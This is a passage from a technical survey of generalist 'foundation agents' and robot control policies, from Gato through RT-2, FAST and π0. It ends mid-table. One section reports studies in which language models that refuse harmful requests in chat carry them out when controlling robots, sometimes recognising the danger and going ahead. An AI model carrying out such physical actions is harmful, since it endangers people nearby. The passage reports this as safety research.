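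Lee and colleagues used poorer data. Their recordings came from 50 stages in the training of DQN agents on each game, from beginner to expert, and totalled 4.1 billion steps. To get good play out of this mixture, they kept Decision Transformer's return-to-go, but trained the network to predict it as well, so that the user doesn't have to choose a target for each game. At each step the program samples a target return R, with a bonus for high returns:

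log P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

The network then predicts the action that goes with that target. κ is 10, and the return tokens run from −20 to 100. Suppose the network predicts a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and a return of 70 with probability 0.1. The bonus multiplies the odds of 70 by about 148, so the program picks 70 as the target about 94% of the time. If the network instead gives 70 a probability of 0.0001, the program picks it only 1.5% of the time. The targets are therefore high but usually plausible.

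The Multi-Game Decision Transformer reached 126% of human level across the 41 games, while the recordings it learned from averaged 101%. Both figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the scores so that a few very good or very bad games don't skew the result. The model beat plain behavioural cloning in 31 of the 41 games, but models trained on a single game were still better overall.

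Performance rose steadily as the network grew from 10 million to 200 million parameters, but CQL, an offline form of Q-learning, did not improve with size. Lee and colleagues think that methods which update one estimate from another become less stable in large networks trained on many games. Their method also benefited from recordings of poor play, doing better with all the recordings than with only the best 10%, whereas behavioural cloning did better with only the best 10%. They had the resources for only one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

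The Atari games also share a screen format and a set of actions, as Lee and colleagues note, so their result provides less evidence than Gato's about a unified representation. Their network also has a very short window of four frames, each of which takes 36 tokens for the image and three for the return, action and reward.

JAT was an attempt to fit more steps into the window. It compresses each observation, with its reward, into one vector and each action into another. Its window of 512 vectors therefore holds 256 steps on any task, 19 times as many as Gato's on Atari and more than 25 times as many on Meta-World. This requires a different encoder for each type of data, including one that pads every list of sensor readings to 377 numbers. The transformer itself is less than a sixth of Gato's size, and training took about nine days on eight graphics processors.

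JAT averaged 31.1% of expert level on Atari, 86.2% on BabyAI and 62.8% on Meta-World. Gallouédec and colleagues advise great caution in comparing these figures with Gato's, because the two teams measured scores against different experts. The Atari average depends heavily on a few games where JAT scored high. The interquartile mean was only 14.1% of expert level, or 37.6% of human level. JAT still beat the average human in 21 of the 57 games.

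One network can store hundreds of skills, including skills with very different inputs and outputs. But in 2022, at least on Atari, a separate network trained for each game was still the better choice.

### What a network can learn to predict

Gato, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and JAT all learn mainly by predicting actions, but a trajectory offers other things to predict. Liu and colleagues list eleven self-supervised objectives, most of which belong to four families. Here s(t) and a(t) are the state and action at step t:

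- Next action: −log P(a(t) | earlier steps, s(t)). This is behavioural cloning with the history added. Some versions also condition on a return or a goal.
- Forward dynamics: −log P(s(t+1) | earlier steps, s(t), a(t)). The network learns how the environment responds, such as where the ball will be on the next screen.
- Inverse dynamics: −log P(a(t) | s(t), s(t+1)). The network sees two successive screens and works out which move connects them.
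- Masked trajectory: −log P(hidden items | visible items). The training program hides random parts of the trajectory, and the network fills them in from what comes before and after.

Only next-action prediction gives a policy directly. A forward model can predict that the ball will go past the paddle, but it doesn't rate that outcome as good or bad, so the agent also needs a planner, as in Trajectory Transformer, or further training with rewards. An inverse model needs the next state, which an agent doesn't have when it chooses an action, but it can be useful for labelling gameplay videos that lack a record of the button presses. Masked prediction is the most flexible. If the user supplies the current state and a desired later state and hides the actions between them, the network fills in actions to get there. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a masked model reached new goals this way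 without fine-tuning.

They identify two cases in which fine-tuning is still necessary. One is when the pretraining data contain a little expert play and a lot of exploration, because a network that predicts such data well will mostly predict poor actions. The other is when the pretraining objective differs a lot from the final task, such as when a network trained to predict states without rewards must then maximize a score. Gato avoids both on its training tasks because it is trained to copy experts and does the same in use. Lee and colleagues avoid the first by having their network predict actions that lead to high returns.

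Researchers can also combine objectives. Reed and colleagues chose not to predict observations, but did not test whether doing so would help. Gallouédec and colleagues did, with the loss

L = w L(observations) + (1 − w) L(actions)

on six tasks from different domains. Without observation prediction, the agent averaged 94.5% of expert level. With w = 0.005 it averaged 99.1%, but with w = 0.5, the largest value they tried, the extra objective seemed to get in the way. Learning some dynamics can therefore help an agent choose actions, even if it never uses the predictions to plan. The test covered tasks that the agent was training on, so it doesn't show whether predicting observations helps with new ones.

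### What happened on new tasks

Most of the scores above are for tasks in the training data, so they measure how much a network can learn rather than how well it generalises to new tasks.

Reed and colleagues taught Gato new tasks by fine-tuning its weights on a small number of demonstrations. They would have preferred to use a prompt alone, as GPT-3's users do, but an informative demonstration was too long to fit in Gato's context window. They held out four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, assembling two parts with a simulated arm, collecting apples in a three-dimensional maze, and playing Atari Boxing. To see which pretraining data mattered, they compared a randomly initialized network with networks pretrained on all the data, only on data from the same domain, or only on text and images.

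In the pole and assembly tasks, which don't use images, pretraining on control data helped, but pretraining on text and images did not. Text and images did help in the maze, perhaps because its scenes look fairly natural. But pretraining on other tasks in the same maze software was enough to get close to the maximum score, and adding the rest of Gato's data made no visible difference. In Boxing, no form of pretraining helped, and the network that started from random weights seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

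Results for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer were better. Lee and colleagues held out five games of different types (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner) and fine-tuned on 1% of the recordings for each. The model beat the other pretraining methods on all five, and larger versions of it did better. Every pretrained network, including one pretrained with CQL, beat CQL trained from scratch on the same 1%. Two of the weaker pretraining methods, one of which used masked prediction, had learned only to represent states. That suggests that the network has to learn about actions as well, although adding action prediction to the masked method made little difference.

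These results are consistent with each other if pretraining mainly helps with tasks close to the training data. Lee and colleagues pretrained on Atari alone and tested on Atari. Gato's training data also included Atari, but among hundreds of other tasks, and pretraining didn't help it on Boxing, the one Atari game in its test. Boxing could be an exception, since no other Atari game was held out. All of these tests involved fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues left open whether their network could play a new game without it.

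The evidence for transfer between domains, such as from games to robots, was weaker still. In 2024, Gallouédec and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work that demonstrated it in generalist agents. Their own agent, JAT, learned BabyAI unusually fast, reaching 90% after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. They guessed that BabyAI's similar tasks helped one another, but they did not prove this, and it would be transfer within a domain.

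Later agents have done much better on new tasks inside known domains. In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in ten domains and tested it on 46 others from the same domains. They gave it 2,500 steps of demonstration and did not change its weights. It reached 102% of the demonstrator's performance in simulated driving, 100% on a set of classic control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains involving energy use in buildings. Gato's context window was too short for this kind of prompting. But Polubarov and colleagues gave up part of Gato's unified format to achieve this. They sorted the tasks into groups with the same observations and actions, and gave each group its own encoder and decoder. A robot with a different set of joints would need a new encoder and decoder, and therefore some training, before it could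 use the network.

### How small mistakes can grow

Agents that learn by imitation have another weakness, which Ross and Bagnell analysed long before Gato in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). A cloned policy learns from the states the expert visited. After a mistake, it may be in a state the expert never reached, where it is likely to make another mistake and end up further from the expert's path.

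Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and never recovers, so a mistake spoils all the remaining steps. Over a task of H steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εH²/2. If ε is 0.001, a task of 100 steps has about 5 spoiled steps and a task of 200 steps has about 19, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of spoiled steps. Ross and Bagnell's general bound also grows with the square of H.

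This is a worst case, and an agent that can return to the expert's path loses much less. The calculation also keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer, although longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. If doubling their length halves ε, the 200-step task has about 10 spoiled steps, the same 5% as the 100-step task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a more precise 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, that a longer horizon need not reduce a policy's performance when it learns by minimising −log π(a | s), the loss Gato already uses.

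The good case depends on the network being able to represent what the expert does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the error of behavioural cloning grew strongly with the horizon, whereas earlier experiments on similar tasks, with networks that could represent the expert, had found little growth. The paper suggests that a network's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that when no available model matches the expert, the error from next-token prediction can exceed that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the horizon. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm is likely to do substantially better.

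A network that imitates hundreds of experts with a short context window probably can't match all of them. In BabyAI, for example, the program that produced JAT's demonstrations could see the whole grid, while JAT saw only part of it. JAT's interquartile mean score there was still 99% of the expert's, so seeing less than the expert does not always hurt performance much.

Continuous actions are harder to imitate. The result of Foster and colleagues relies on the network matching the expert's actions exactly. A network can learn to do this with button presses, but its motor commands will always differ slightly from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away on their own. In their construction, two possible environments call for opposite corrections, and the agent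 can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is in. A policy that imitates the expert closely enough will make one of the two unstable. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

The proof covers smooth policies that choose one action for each state, possibly with constant noise added. Gato samples its actions from intervals and takes a history as input, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but Gato may still have the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that demonstrations covering a wider spread of states can reduce the error, as can predicting several actions at once and carrying them all out before observing again, which robotics researchers call action chunking.

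*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that chunking reduces compounding error because the policy predicts the expert's actions from past states. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error, but a policy that predicts a single action from an older state gets the same reduction while making as many decisions as a policy without chunking.

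Another remedy is to let the agent make its mistakes during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced an algorithm called DAgger. An expert corrects the actions that the policy chose, much as in the remedy that Ortega and colleagues later proposed for delusions, and each round of training uses all the corrections so far. After several rounds, the training data include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. However, keeping an expert available throughout training would be expensive for hundreds of tasks.

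Reinforcement learning provides similar experience without an expert. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent for robot control, games and computer interfaces, built from a pretrained model of text and images. After supervised training on demonstrations, the agent was capable but rarely robust to its own mistakes, so its developers trained it further with reinforcement learning in simulators. The final agent picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83% of the time, more often than a specialist policy with access to the simulator's exact state.

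## 2024: the foundation agent defined

Gato and its successors could store hundreds of skills in one network, but they usually needed fine-tuning to learn a new one, and nobody had shown that training on games helped them control robots. In July 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed the foundation agent as the direction research should take, in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper is mostly an argument and a research plan, with one small experiment.

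Liu and colleagues argue by analogy with large language models (LLMs), whose success they attribute to three ingredients. Internet text gave the models broad knowledge. Self-supervised pretraining gave them one representation of text and one way of stating tasks. Later training on human preferences taught them to do what users ask. Liu and colleagues plan to find a counterpart to each ingredient in decision making.

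### The three-stage roadmap

The first stage is to collect or generate interactive data as trajectories. Demonstrations like Gato's are one source, but they are expensive, whether people record them or specialist agents produce them. Simulators are another. Liu and colleagues are hopeful about video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which could supply an endless variety of worlds to practise in, but they point out that video can't represent every problem. For example, managing a power grid has little to do with what things look like. Training a network to produce realistic video also doesn't make it favour good actions over bad ones.

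The analogy with language is weak at this stage because language researchers found most of their data ready-made. Jim Fan, who co-leads Nvidia's research on agents for robots and games, explained the difference in a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab*. The internet is full of videos of people handling objects, but they don't include the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. Simulators can provide the commands and run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, but their physics and images never quite match the real world. Recordings from real robots avoid this mismatch, but they require paid operators and accumulate no faster than 24 hours a day per robot.

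The second stage is self-supervised pretraining on these trajectories, after which the model is adapted to particular tasks through fine-tuning or prompting. The network learns to compress a trajectory into a much smaller set of numbers that keeps what matters for later decisions. Each item in the sequence needs a code for its content, one for its position in time and one for its type, which distinguishes actions from observations. Designers also choose how finely to divide the data. A robot's 11 sensor readings can become 11 tokens, as in Gato, or a single vector, as in JAT, and Liu and colleagues leave open which is better. Much of this pretraining needs no rewards, so it can use large amounts of unlabelled and mediocre behaviour.

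In the third stage, the agent is combined with an LLM, which contributes knowledge of the world and, according to Liu and colleagues, human values. The LLM can help with memory, with planning and with turning plans into actions. One of their examples is Voyager, a 2023 agent from Fan's group that plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build without a fixed goal. As Fan describes it, Voyager works in four steps:

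1. A program converts the three-dimensional game world into text.
2. GPT-4, an LLM, reads the text and writes code that calls the game's basic actions.
3. If the code fails, GPT-4 receives the error and corrects the code.
4. Code that works goes into a library of skills, and the agent can retrieve it when a similar situation comes up.

Liu and colleagues expect that adding an LLM will reduce the training data needed for each new task, make decisions fit human preferences, and provide written reasoning that people can inspect. They also warn that LLMs sometimes generate false statements, and that an agent acting on such statements could do serious harm in safety-critical work.

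### Three obstacles

Liu and colleagues name three reasons why the recipe for language models may be hard to repeat.

First, the raw data are low-level. The sentence "the cup is on the table" names the relevant objects and their relation, whereas a robot with a camera has to work these out from thousands of pixel values. A unified representation has to cover both kinds of data. Researchers have tried converting everything into text, video, code or pairs of text and images, but Liu and colleagues doubt that one medium can carry all the necessary information. For instance, a text description of a hand unscrewing a lid would normally leave out the pressure on each finger.

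The wide gaps between domains are an obstacle to a unified policy interface. Liu and colleagues hope that theory will help, and suggest extending the Markov decision process to mixed kinds of input and action, such as movements and spoken replies, and working out mathematically how pretraining affects later learning. It isn't clear why this would close the gaps. A proof that a training method finds the best policy would be valuable for safety, but it would not by itself help a network apply what it learned from Atari to a robot arm. Gato already used one output format for both without such theory, but transfer between them remained unproven.

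The third obstacle is that agents have to choose actions in a changing world, often without a fixed goal or end point. In such open-ended tasks, an agent has to keep learning without forgetting old skills, handle situations nobody anticipated, and set its own goals. Most of the methods Liu and colleagues review still need a person to supply the goal. A policy of the form π(a | h, g) has the same limitation, because it takes the task g as an input. In Voyager, Fan's group gave one standing instruction, to find as many new items as possible, and GPT-4 supplied both the specific tasks and the actions.

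### One model or several

The definition leaves open whether a foundation agent is one network or a combination of several. A single network would follow Gato's example, but Liu and colleagues worry that it would be complex and hard to interpret. The alternative is to connect existing language or vision models to a smaller model that makes the decisions. This uses each model's existing strengths, but the models may not work well together, and the agent inherits their faults. Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on the task.

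Fan's more concrete reason for splitting the agent up is timing. Planning might need one decision per second, while the muscles of a hand grasping a cup need small corrections about 1,000 times per second. Fitting both into one model is hard. But separate models have to communicate, and in 2024 Fan considered it an open question whether they should use text or vectors that only the networks can read. A single model would also be cleaner and easier to maintain.

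### How the foundation agent differs from other agents

An appendix to the position paper distinguishes foundation agents from task-specific agents and LLM-based agents. It does not cover every point for all three types, so some cells in this table are empty.

| | Foundation agent | Task-specific agent | LLM-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Several modalities, such as images and text | By implication, only what its task provides | Not specified |
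| Adaptation | Adapts to new tasks and domains, with few or no examples in a prompt | Conventional reinforcement learning starts from scratch for each task | Not specified |
| Kind of task | Physical planning, optimising decisions, and games with two or more players, in physical and virtual worlds | The task it was trained for | Mainly language and knowledge tasks |
| Role of the LLM | Optional component | Not specified | Core of the decision making |

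The distinction between foundation agents and task-specific agents is fairly clear, at least in principle. A DQN trained on Breakout is task-specific, while an agent that could play an unfamiliar game after reading a prompt would be a foundation agent.

The distinction between foundation agents and LLM-based agents is much less clear. It rests on the kind of task and the role of the LLM, but the kind of task only describes what LLM-based agents mostly did at the time. An LLM that planned a robot's movements would already blur the distinction, as researchers found when they gave general-purpose models direct control of robots in 2026. The role of the LLM doesn't clearly separate the two either, because none of the three characteristics of foundation agents rules out an LLM at the core. Voyager has one, yet Liu and colleagues repeatedly cite it as progress toward foundation agents.

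They apply the definition loosely elsewhere too. One of their examples, AlphaFold 3, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. They describe it as consistent with a unified representation and policy interface, but it makes a prediction and stops, so it lacks the third characteristic, interactive decision-making.

Liu and colleagues also don't set a threshold for any of the characteristics, such as a number of domains or a level of performance on unfamiliar tasks. They compare Gato, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, two other generalist agents and their own, and describe all five as "still far from" a true foundation agent. Their statement that foundation agents "exhibit enhanced credit assignment" is therefore hard to read as a finding, and researchers could only begin to test it later, on LLM-based agents.

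### The case study

Liu and colleagues' own agent has 25 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Gato. Pretraining took eight hours on four consumer graphics cards. The data came from ten tasks:

- Five simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a one-legged robot hop, making a "cheetah" run, and making a two-legged "walker" stand and run.
- Five Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Gopher, Qbert and Seaquest.

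For each task, Liu and colleagues trained a specialist agent by reinforcement learning for a million steps and kept both its good and bad trajectories. The transformer learned to predict the next action from up to 50 steps of images and actions. They then fine-tuned it on one new task of each kind, making the walker walk and playing Pong. For fine-tuning, they added returns to the input and used Lee and colleagues' method of aiming for high returns.

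They ran the fine-tuning with one random seed and published still frames from the last of 50 evaluation episodes. They gave no scores and made no comparison with other methods, saying they wanted only to demonstrate feasibility. The frames can't show whether pretraining helped. Testing that would have required training the same network from random weights on the same recordings, as Reed and colleagues had done for Gato.

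The new tasks were also close to the old ones. Two of the five control tasks used in pretraining had the same walker as the new control task, so the network had already been trained on observations of its body and on its motor commands. The pretraining data did not include Pong, but it contained five other games from the same system. A harder test would be to pretrain on the games alone and see whether the network then learned the walker task any faster.

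The experiment also provides little evidence about sample efficiency. The fine-tuning data were a random 10% of the trajectories from a specialist agent that had learned the new task by trial and error, so collecting them had already required the interaction that a foundation agent is supposed to save. The network did need fewer examples than the specialist generated, but a network without pretraining might have succeeded with the same number.

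The agent also met only part of the definition. Its pretraining data left out rewards, so the pretrained representation did not cover feedback. It learned motor commands with a squared-error loss and button presses with a loss for discrete choices, whereas Gato treated both as tokens from one vocabulary. The case study covered only the first two stages of the roadmap and did not reach the later step of adding an LLM.

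### Whether language models bring human values with them

Liu and colleagues write that the best LLMs are "inherently human-aligned" and can therefore make decisions that fit human values. But by their own account, the alignment isn't inherent, because it comes from fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences. That training has mostly concerned the text a model writes, and they assume it will also govern an agent's actions.

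Models that refuse harmful instructions in chat often follow them when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven leading models on harmful instructions and changed only how they responded: by writing text, by writing a program to move a two-armed robot, or by seeing through a camera and setting the position of the grippers or the angles of the joints. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18–25% once they controlled the simulated robot, even when the researchers told them what the objects were.

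Refusal rates on a physical robot were similar to those in simulation, which suggests that the models didn't comply just because nothing in a simulation can get hurt. Six models that controlled the grippers' position refused in 18% of 612 trials on the robot, compared with 19% in simulation. Three that controlled the joints refused in 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused no harmful requests on the real robot, although it refused every one in text.

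The transcripts suggest several kinds of failure. Sometimes the model didn't notice the hazard, or named it without working out what would follow. These are failures of understanding, and a model with excellent values could make them. In other cases the model recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. When models did refuse, it was often because they weren't sure what an object was, not because the action was harmful.

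In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), models that controlled a robotic health attendant complied with harmful instructions 54.4% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that the output format may contribute. Robot software usually requires commands in a strict format, and models that reliably refuse in ordinary prose are known to refuse less when their output must be structured. If the format does contribute, the problem would affect software agents too. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, cites work in which such agents refused a harmful request in text but carried it out by calling a tool.

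Training on actions can help a model refuse dangerous tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) studies π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a model of images and text trained further on robot data to output robot actions. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on safe tasks only, then used it to control a real robot arm and gave it matching dangerous instructions that called for similar movements. It completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks and 46.0% of the safe ones. When they added examples of refusal to the fine-tuning, it completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks and 47.4% of the safe ones.

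An arm that starts a dangerous task and drops the object also fails to complete it, so a low completion rate can be misleading. But this arm was as capable on safe tasks as before, so clumsiness is unlikely to explain the lower rate. The result suggests that an agent can learn to refuse harmful actions with little loss of its other skills, at least for hazards like the ones tested. Learning to refuse took additional training on the robot's own tasks. An LLM added in the third stage of the roadmap would probably need such training too, so that stage has its own data problem.

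### Other meanings of "foundation agent"

Fan had already proposed the term in 2023 for a single model that generalises along three axes: the skills it can perform, the bodies it can control, and the realities, virtual or physical, in which it can act. This definition is about what the agent can do, while Liu and colleagues' characteristics are mostly about how it works. Fan's definition includes a model that plays games and controls many robots, whatever its internal format, but excludes a model that controls only one kind of robot and a software assistant that can't control a physical body. By this standard, Nvidia's own GR00T project, which concentrated on humanoid robots in 2024, was a step toward a foundation agent.

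In a post about a TED talk on the subject, Fan suggests that an agent able to master 10,000 varied simulated realities may well generalise to the physical world, which would be the 10,001st. The idea comes from domain randomisation, in which researchers train a robot in many copies of a simulation with different gravity, friction and weights. Fan's group used it to train a robot dog that could balance on a yoga ball in the real world without further training. This is good evidence that varied simulations can help a single skill transfer to reality, but much weaker evidence that an agent could go from Minecraft to a kitchen, because the simulations varied the physical properties and not the kind of task.

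Fan also expects a generalist model later specialised for one task to outperform a model built for that task from the start, as happened in language processing. Lee and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on new Atari games are consistent with this.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term much more broadly. It reviews 87 agents that operate computers and phones, and calls an agent a foundation agent if its policy is a general pretrained model. The model can be an LLM, a VLA or any other kind whose broad pretraining lets it take on new tasks with few or no examples. GPT-4 prompted to fill in web forms qualifies, even if it does nothing else. The survey contrasts foundation agents with specialised agents, which use a custom network that learns in a particular environment. A specialised agent may include a pretrained part, such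 as an image encoder, as long as that part is not itself the policy.

Sager and colleagues add that the two types usually remember the past differently. With o for the current observation and i for the user's instruction, their policies are:

- Foundation agent: π(a | o, i, h), where h is a record of earlier observations and actions, often shortened to fit the context window.
- Specialised agent: π(a | o, i, m), where m is a memory of fixed size that a trained network updates at each step.

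Many of the foundation agents in the survey rely on prompting alone and cannot permanently improve in a particular environment. They meet the survey's definition because of how they were pretrained, whether or not they can control more than one kind of device.

Other researchers apply the term to the systems that Liu and colleagues had set apart as LLM-based agents. Bang Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, start from LLMs and describe agents with modules loosely modelled on the human brain, including memory, a world model, goals, rewards and emotion. They explicitly contrast this with the 2024 definition, in a passage reprinted in RealKM magazine's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025). They emphasize an agent's inner processes, and say it should revise its memory and strategies and break down abstract goals by itself. Their definition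 includes both text-only agents and robots. Gato would fall outside it, because it maps a short history directly to an action and has no goals or lasting memory of its own.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a foundation agent more specifically, as an agent with an LLM at the centre of a loop in which it observes, reasons, acts and revises its behaviour, often over thousands of steps. Coding assistants and automated researchers are typical examples. This definition excludes any agent without a language model, however many tasks it can do. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow a vision-language model or a world model in place of the LLM, but also expect the agent to have tools and manage its memory.

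The change of meaning also changes which problems look important. For an agent that works in text, the first two obstacles of 2024 largely disappear. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes natural language as the unified interface through which such agents combine perception, reasoning and tools. It also treats an agent's policy as the joint product of the model's weights and the software around it, so a developer can change the policy by rewriting the software, without any training. The remaining difficulties come from long tasks. Wang and colleagues worry about agents that drift from the original goal, or repeat a plan without accounting for the result of the last action. Huang and colleagues focus on histories that become too long for the context window.

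The two lines of work sometimes overlap. Guanzhi Wang's doctoral thesis, *Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2026), which had Fan on its committee, combines internet videos and tutorials, LLMs that plan and acquire skills without weight updates, and VLAs that control games and robots directly. Wang treats all of these as parts of one recipe for foundation agents, although an agent that relies on an LLM to make its decisions would count as something else under the 2024 appendix.

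## 2023–2026: one robot policy for many bodies

Robotics is the main test of a unified policy interface, because robots differ in their joints, their cameras and what their commands mean. A command may specify a position for one arm and a speed for another. Gato showed that a single output vocabulary could represent all such commands. Robotics researchers later asked whether a policy could also use what a pretrained model had learned from the web, and whether recordings of one robot would help control another.

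### Robot actions as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in *RT-2* (2023). They started with models of up to 55 billion parameters that answer questions about images. To control a robot, the model answers a question about what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and its answer is a string of numbers such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number controls whether the episode ends. The next three move the gripper along each axis, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens.

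RT-2 divides the range of each continuous action value into 256 equal bins and outputs the bin number. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm either way in one step, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide. Neither of the two base models needed new layers to output these numbers. One already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, and in the other, Brohan and colleagues reassigned the 256 least used tokens to actions.

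The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed it with the original web data so that the model would not forget what it had learned from the web. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a transformer with 35 million parameters trained on the same robot data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. It could also follow instructions such as to push a can onto a picture of a heart, although no robot demonstration included such symbols.

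RT-2 could apply a pushing motion from its robot demonstrations to a new target, but it did not learn any new motions from the web data. The largest version ran on remote servers and produced only one to three actions per second.

### What pooling data gained

RT-2's demonstrations came from a single robot platform. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether data from one type of robot could improve control of another. It combined 60 existing datasets, containing more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. The training experiments used nine of these types, all arms.

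O'Neill and colleagues converted every action to seven numbers describing how the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of a robot arm, moves, rotates and opens. The same format works for arms with different joints, because a six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm can both move a gripper 2 cm forward, and each arm's own software can work out the joint angles. But the researchers did not align the coordinate axes across robots, and some datasets recorded positions while others recorded speeds. The same seven numbers could therefore produce very different movements on two robots.

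Pooling helped most where data were scarce. On five small datasets, they compared RT-1-X, an RT-1 network trained on the pooled data, with the method each lab had developed for its own robot. RT-1-X won on four, and its average success rate was 50% higher. On large datasets, the result depended on the size of the network:

| Robot and test site | RT-1, trained on this robot's data | RT-1-X, pooled data (35 million parameters) | RT-2-X, pooled data (55 billion parameters) |
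|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's mobile robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The small network seems to have lacked the capacity for so many robots. The large one avoided the loss, but its web pretraining could explain its scores just as well as the pooled data could.

A fairer comparison used two 55-billion-parameter models, one trained on robot data from Google's robot alone and the other on the pooled data. O'Neill and colleagues tested both on Google's robot, using skills that appeared only in the WidowX data. Pooling raised the success rate from 27.3% to 75.8%. Without the WidowX data in training, the pooled model reached 42.8%, so much of the gain probably came from that one arm's data. Pooling did not make the robot more robust to unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (62% against 61%). O'Neill and colleagues did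 not test any robot that was missing from the training data.

### Compressing actions before predicting them

The RT-X robots received 3 to 10 commands per second. A two-armed robot folding a shirt can need 50 commands per second, each with 14 numbers, or 700 tokens per second if each number is binned separately into one token.

The large number of tokens slows the robot down and also interferes with learning. At 50 commands per second, a joint barely moves from one command to the next, so a network can predict most tokens well just by copying earlier ones. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small transformer that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the number of steps sampled from each curve rose from 25 to 800, the error grew sharply, until the network just repeated the first value, even though the curves were no more complicated.

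Their remedy, FAST, compresses the actions first:

1. Take a chunk of actions, usually one second long. Rescale each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of its values in the training data become −1 and 1.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images, to each dimension. This rewrites the movement as a sum of cosine waves. The slow waves describe its overall shape and the fast ones describe sudden changes.
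3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round it to a whole number. Most of the fast waves become zero.
4. List the whole numbers for all dimensions, starting with the slowest waves, and shorten the list with byte-pair encoding, which gives common combinations a token of their own.

Suppose one joint's commands are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With the standard scaling, the transform gives 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02. Step 3 turns these into 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two nonzero numbers describe the movement with a small error. A multiplier larger than 10 would reduce the error but produce more tokens.

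For shirt folding, FAST reduced the 700 tokens to 53. In most datasets, it used about 30 tokens per arm for each second of movement, regardless of how many commands the robot received. Policies trained with ordinary bins made no progress on folding shirts or clearing a table at 20 commands per second, while policies trained with FAST learned both.

### Turning noise into actions

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, had taken another approach a few months earlier, which avoids action tokens altogether. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds an "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of 3 billion. The action expert outputs 50 actions at once as continuous numbers, using a method called flow matching. Training works as follows:

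1. Take a recorded chunk of actions A and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size.
2. Pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε.
3. Train the network v to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, by minimising ‖v(A(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖². Here o contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions.

To act, the program starts with fresh noise and takes ten steps, A ← A + 0.1 v(A, o). If a recorded command is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the correct direction is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 move A from −0.4 to 0.6.

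Flow matching can represent several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained with squared error to predict the action directly would predict the average, and the robot would hit the cup. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to either path. Binned tokens can also represent both paths, but they round each action to the nearest bin.

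Pertsch and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens. Trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, it matched the original with a fifth of the computing time. It also followed instructions better on DROID, a large and varied public dataset from a single-arm robot. But it took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for flow matching, because it has to run the main language model once for each of 30 to 60 tokens. The flow version takes ten steps through the much smaller action expert.

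| Method | Precision | Speed | Training and transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
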